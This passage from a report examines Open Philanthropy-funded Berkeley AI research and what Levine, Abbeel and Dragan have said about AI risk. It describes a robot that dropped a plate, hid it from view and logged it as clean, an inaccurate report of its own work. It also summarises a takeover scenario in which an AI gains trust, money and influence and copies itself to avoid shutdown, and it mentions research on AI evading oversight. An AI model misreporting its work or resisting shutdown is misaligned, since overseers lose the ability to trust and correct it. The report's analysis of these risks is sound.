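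The method can extract good behavior from bad data. Chen and colleagues used a task called Key-to-Door, in which an agent passes through three rooms. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door in the last room, but only if it picked up a key in the first. Suppose the data contain 1,000 random attempts. The agent starts toward the key in 500 of them and succeeds in 25. It starts the other way in the other 500 and succeeds in 5. Plain imitation would learn nothing useful from these data, because only half the attempts start toward the key. But 25 of the 30 successful attempts started that way, so if the user asks for a reward of 1, the network should start toward the key 83% of the time.

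With 10,000 random attempts to learn from, Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time, compared with 13.3% for Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a leading method that Levine had co-developed. CQL has to pass information about the reward back through every step from the door to the key, and it did so poorly over that distance. But a much simpler method, imitating only the successful attempts, reached 95.1%. Decision Transformer did better than CQL on two of four Atari games, slightly worse on a third and far worse on the fourth.

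### Did safety money pay for more capable AI?

Decision Transformer is general capability research. Chen and colleagues wanted to apply the methods that had made language models successful to reinforcement learning, and they did not set out to solve a safety problem. Open Philanthropy made the 2018 grant as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. If some of that money helped make AI more capable, it may have left less time to deal with those risks.

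The paper does overlap with the grant's terms, which covered generative models and reinforcement learning, and it touches on a safety problem. Many reinforcement learning methods learn to estimate future reward and then look for actions with the highest estimate, which can lead them to exploit errors in the estimate. Chen and colleagues suggested that Decision Transformer might perform well because it avoids this kind of search, but they did not test whether that made the system safer. Avoiding the search also would not help with a badly specified goal. If Alice asked for the 7 points that her written reward gives the direct route, Decision Transformer would break the vase.

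A better defense is that Open Philanthropy may have contributed little. It was one of three funders, and the paper does not give their shares or identify which Open Philanthropy award was involved. The center grant, then in roughly its last year, also supported Abbeel's work. Open Philanthropy's money may have covered a few months of one student's salary, or much more.

Chen and colleagues mention that Michael Janner and others proposed a very similar system, Trajectory Transformer, at the same time, which suggests that the idea would have appeared without the grant. But Janner was the Levine student whose thesis thanks Open Philanthropy. This defense is less convincing because the funder was supporting people behind both versions.

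Open Philanthropy meant the 2018 grant to support students. If its main result was trained researchers, the subject of one paper matters less than what the students went on to do. That argument works only if enough of them moved into safety research, since students who learn to build more capable systems may keep building them.

The visual planning papers raise a milder form of the same problem. Liu and colleagues gave people something to inspect, but they also made robots better at reaching their goals, and most of their comparisons measure that. Their work does give a person a chance to stop the robot before it moves, whereas Decision Transformer lets the user ask for a number without showing in advance how the system will reach it.

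## What the researchers have said about AI risk

A researcher could take Open Philanthropy's money without sharing its worries about advanced AI, so the only good evidence of what Levine, Abbeel and Dragan think is what they have said or signed. Some of these statements commit them more than others. Someone who signs a one-sentence declaration agrees to every word, while a co-author of a long paper accepts the whole text but may have argued against parts of it. An interview gives a person's own words, though often unprepared ones. Researchers write funding proposals to persuade a funder whose interests they know.

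### Levine: release robots, watch and adjust

In their 2017 proposal, Levine and Dragan called the optimization of a fixed goal "the main source of concern" for long-term AI safety. They wanted to add practical evidence to the theoretical work on superintelligent agents, meaning AI far more capable than people. They also planned to test a hypothesis from that work, that robots will ignore human oversight and even try to deter it. People would stop a robot in the middle of a task, or guide it, and the researchers would watch whether it learned ways around them. Levine and Dragan attributed this hypothesis to others and did not say how likely a catastrophe was.

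Levine has since co-founded Physical Intelligence, which builds general-purpose AI models for controlling robots, and he remains at Berkeley. In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he first said only that a robot that could run a household by itself would take less than ten years. When Patel pressed him for a number, he gave a median estimate of five years.

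Patel inferred that robots would then be able to do most blue-collar work, but Levine expected them to start with narrow tasks and human help, and would not guess what share of physical work they could take over. His estimate is therefore about when robots will be useful and can't be read as a date for dangerous AI.

When Patel suggested that society should plan for full automation, Levine called this reasonable "at some level" but warned that technology rarely develops as people expect. He said education was the best protection against the harmful effects of change.

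Levine spoke about AI safety more directly in The Peterman Post's *Sergey Levine*, an undated interview that mentions events of 2026. He noted that Stuart Russell had been raising the subject for over a decade. He said the important problems depend partly on how society reacts to AI and which tools it adopts, both of which are hard to foresee. His company's approach is therefore to put robots into the world, see what goes right and wrong, and adjust. Levine admitted this was not a very satisfying answer. He also expected AI that can act in the physical world to cause more concern than AI that can only use computers.

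He said that a robot in a home needs to be safer than one working among trained staff. But a robot arm that drops something fragile is much less dangerous than a car that hits a person, so he thought companies could begin with jobs in which mistakes do little harm.

Levine has a commercial interest in this approach, because robots in use collect data that improve the company's models, and better models let it put more robots to use. But he was already arguing for real-world experiments in 2017, years before the company existed. The proposal then was for laboratory-scale studies to find the pitfalls of autonomous robots that would soon arrive, whereas Levine now expects to learn much of this by releasing the robots.

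He also described a robot that kept written notes of its progress while washing three plates. It dropped one plate, drove to where the plate was out of sight, and noted it as clean. Levine compared this to something a child might do, and used it to show that robots' mistakes have started to make sense. He gave no sign that he thought the robot was hiding the plate on purpose. Still, anyone relying on the robot's notes would have counted three clean plates, which is close to the kind of easily missed failure he and Dragan had set out to look for in 2017.

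### Abbeel: an interview and a consensus paper

In July 2018, four months before the grant to Abbeel and Tamar, Hinssen asked Abbeel how dark the future of AI might be (*Everything is going to be touched by AI*, 2018). Abbeel saw no reason why a fully intelligent machine could not be built, although it might need a very big computer and a lot of interaction with the world. He said that estimates of how long it would take varied widely.

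He then said that Bill Gates and Elon Musk were worried because they thought there was perhaps a 0.1% or 1% chance of full AI within five years, and its effects would be so great that even this was enough reason to start thinking about it. In expectation, a 0.1% chance of affecting 8 billion people is equivalent to a certainty of affecting 8 million. Abbeel ended by saying that people should take the matter very seriously, but it is unclear whether he was speaking for himself or still summarizing Gates and Musk. He did not say what he thought might go wrong.

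Abbeel later co-authored a paper that took a much stronger position. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) warned that people could permanently lose control of advanced AI and that this could end in human extinction. *Science* published the paper in May 2024. Abbeel, Dragan and Russell are among its 25 authors, but Levine and Tamar are not.

The argument starts from objective misspecification, the problem in the example of Alice and the vase. Training data also never cover every situation, so a system may pursue unwanted goals in unfamiliar ones.

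Bengio and colleagues then wrote that a very capable system pursuing such a goal could win people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers and copy itself onto other computers so that nobody could switch it off. On avoiding human intervention, they cited *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), which Abbeel and Dragan wrote with Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell.

People might also give up control without any scheming by the AI. Suppose two companies use AI to make decisions, but only one pays staff to check those decisions. If the other company is faster and cheaper, the first may have to drop its checks or lose its customers. Bengio and colleagues thought armies and governments could face the same pressure.

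They also warned of terrorism, mass manipulation, surveillance and automated warfare, and rejected the idea that people must choose between addressing present harms and preparing for future ones. They wrote that the world must take seriously the possibility that AI will outperform people in many critical areas within "the current decade or the next", which means by about 2040.

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress," a 2024 paper that Abbeel and Dragan wrote with other researchers, calls on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It cites estimates that only 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety, though that figure doesn't measure spending. It also calls on companies to commit in advance to specific safety measures they would take if their systems developed specific dangerous abilities.

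They asked governments to:

- set up expert institutions with enough money and authority to act quickly;
- require developers to report incidents, protect whistleblowers, register their most advanced systems and give outside auditors full access from the start of development;
- make those developers show that their plans keep risks acceptably low, as aircraft and medical device makers already do;
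- hold developers liable for harm that they could have foreseen and prevented;
- prepare to license the most capable future systems, limit their use in important roles and, if necessary, stop their development.

Bengio and colleagues wanted the strictest requirements to start automatically when AI gains certain abilities. For example, a government could require extra security for any system that can copy itself onto other computers without help. If no system ever gains that ability, the rule places almost no burden on developers. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance can therefore support the same rule.

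The paper is the clearest evidence that Abbeel takes the possibility of catastrophe seriously. But it doesn't show which parts he wrote or cared about most, and its wording is probably a compromise among 25 authors. He declared business interests as a co-founder of the robotics company Covariant and an investment partner at AIX Ventures.

Abbeel may now be leading Amazon's work on a frontier model, one meant to rival the most advanced AI systems. In July, *Amazon Is Gutting Its AI Division After Sustained Failure* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that Amazon was moving resources from its AI labs to a new project under a "noted AI robotics guru". The description fits Abbeel but does not confirm that he leads the project. The next day, *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amazon was dropping most of its existing models to concentrate on a single frontier model.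 If he does lead that work, Abbeel is building the kind of system that he and his co-authors wanted governments to watch most closely.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our People* lists Abbeel as a Berkeley professor and includes AI safety among his research interests. This is weak evidence that he still holds that post, because some of the biographies are badly out of date. One still describes a colleague's July 2018 move to Princeton as upcoming.

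### Dragan: a signature on extinction risk

Of the three, only Dragan appears on the public list of signatories to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. The one-sentence statement, published in 2023, calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder, and Moskovitz, its main donor, also signed it.

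By signing, Dragan endorsed the view that extinction is a serious enough possibility to deserve worldwide attention. The sentence gives no probability, date, cause or policy, so her signature does not show her views on those. Levine, Abbeel and Tamar are not on the list, but this does not show what they think, because the list may be incomplete and people decline to sign things for many reasons.

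The paper by Bengio and colleagues contains the detail that the statement lacks, and Dragan, as a co-author, accepted its account of the dangers, the timing and the remedies. Like Abbeel, she may not have agreed equally with every part. But in her case the signature on the statement is separate evidence that she takes the risk of extinction seriously.

According to the paper's declaration of interests, Dragan joined Google DeepMind after she and her co-authors had written it. She signed the statement as a Berkeley professor, so she seems to have taken both positions before she worked at a leading AI company. Several of the paper's demands, including outside audits and legal liability, would apply to companies like DeepMind.

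Bengio and colleagues also cite two research papers that Dragan co-wrote. One, from 2023, is about the limits of training AI on people's judgments of its behavior, and they cite it to support the point that more capable systems can produce false but convincing answers. The other, from March 2024, is about testing advanced models for dangerous abilities. Both show that Dragan was working on large AI models as well as robots, but they are not statements about how likely she thinks a catastrophe is.

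### When is it safe to learn from mistakes?

Abbeel and Dragan endorsed the argument by Bengio and colleagues that society should prepare for the largest risks well before they appear, because being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. Levine's advice to release robots and then adjust seems to conflict with this position. He doubts that anyone can anticipate the important problems well enough.

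One advantage of his approach is that it reveals rare faults sooner. If a fault shows up about once in 10,000 hours of work, a laboratory with 10 robots, each working 10 hours a day, would see it about once every 100 days. A company with 1,000 robots on the same schedule would see it about once a day. Bengio and colleagues made the related point that developers often discover AI models' unexpected abilities only after release.

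But the value of finding a fault this way depends on how much damage the fault does. If it breaks a plate, the company can fix it after losing one plate. If it starts a fire, somebody may lose their house before the company learns of the fault. And if people permanently lose control of a powerful system, they can't apply what they learned.

Levine made a similar distinction in his conversation with Patel. He said that many parents would let a child wash the dishes alone, because a broken dish is a small loss, but nobody would let a teenager learn to drive alone. For more dangerous tasks, Levine hoped common sense would help. A language model can predict what might happen on a floor with a "slippery" sign, so a robot using one does not have to learn by falling. This should work best for dangers that people have often described. It offers less protection against kinds of failure that nobody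 has seen before, which Bengio and colleagues feared most from highly capable AI.

The two positions are compatible if Levine's advice applies only to robots whose mistakes people can correct, but he has not said which robots those are. Physical Intelligence is trying to build models that could, in principle, control any robot to do any task. In some of those tasks, as in driving, people will not always be able to correct a robot's mistakes.
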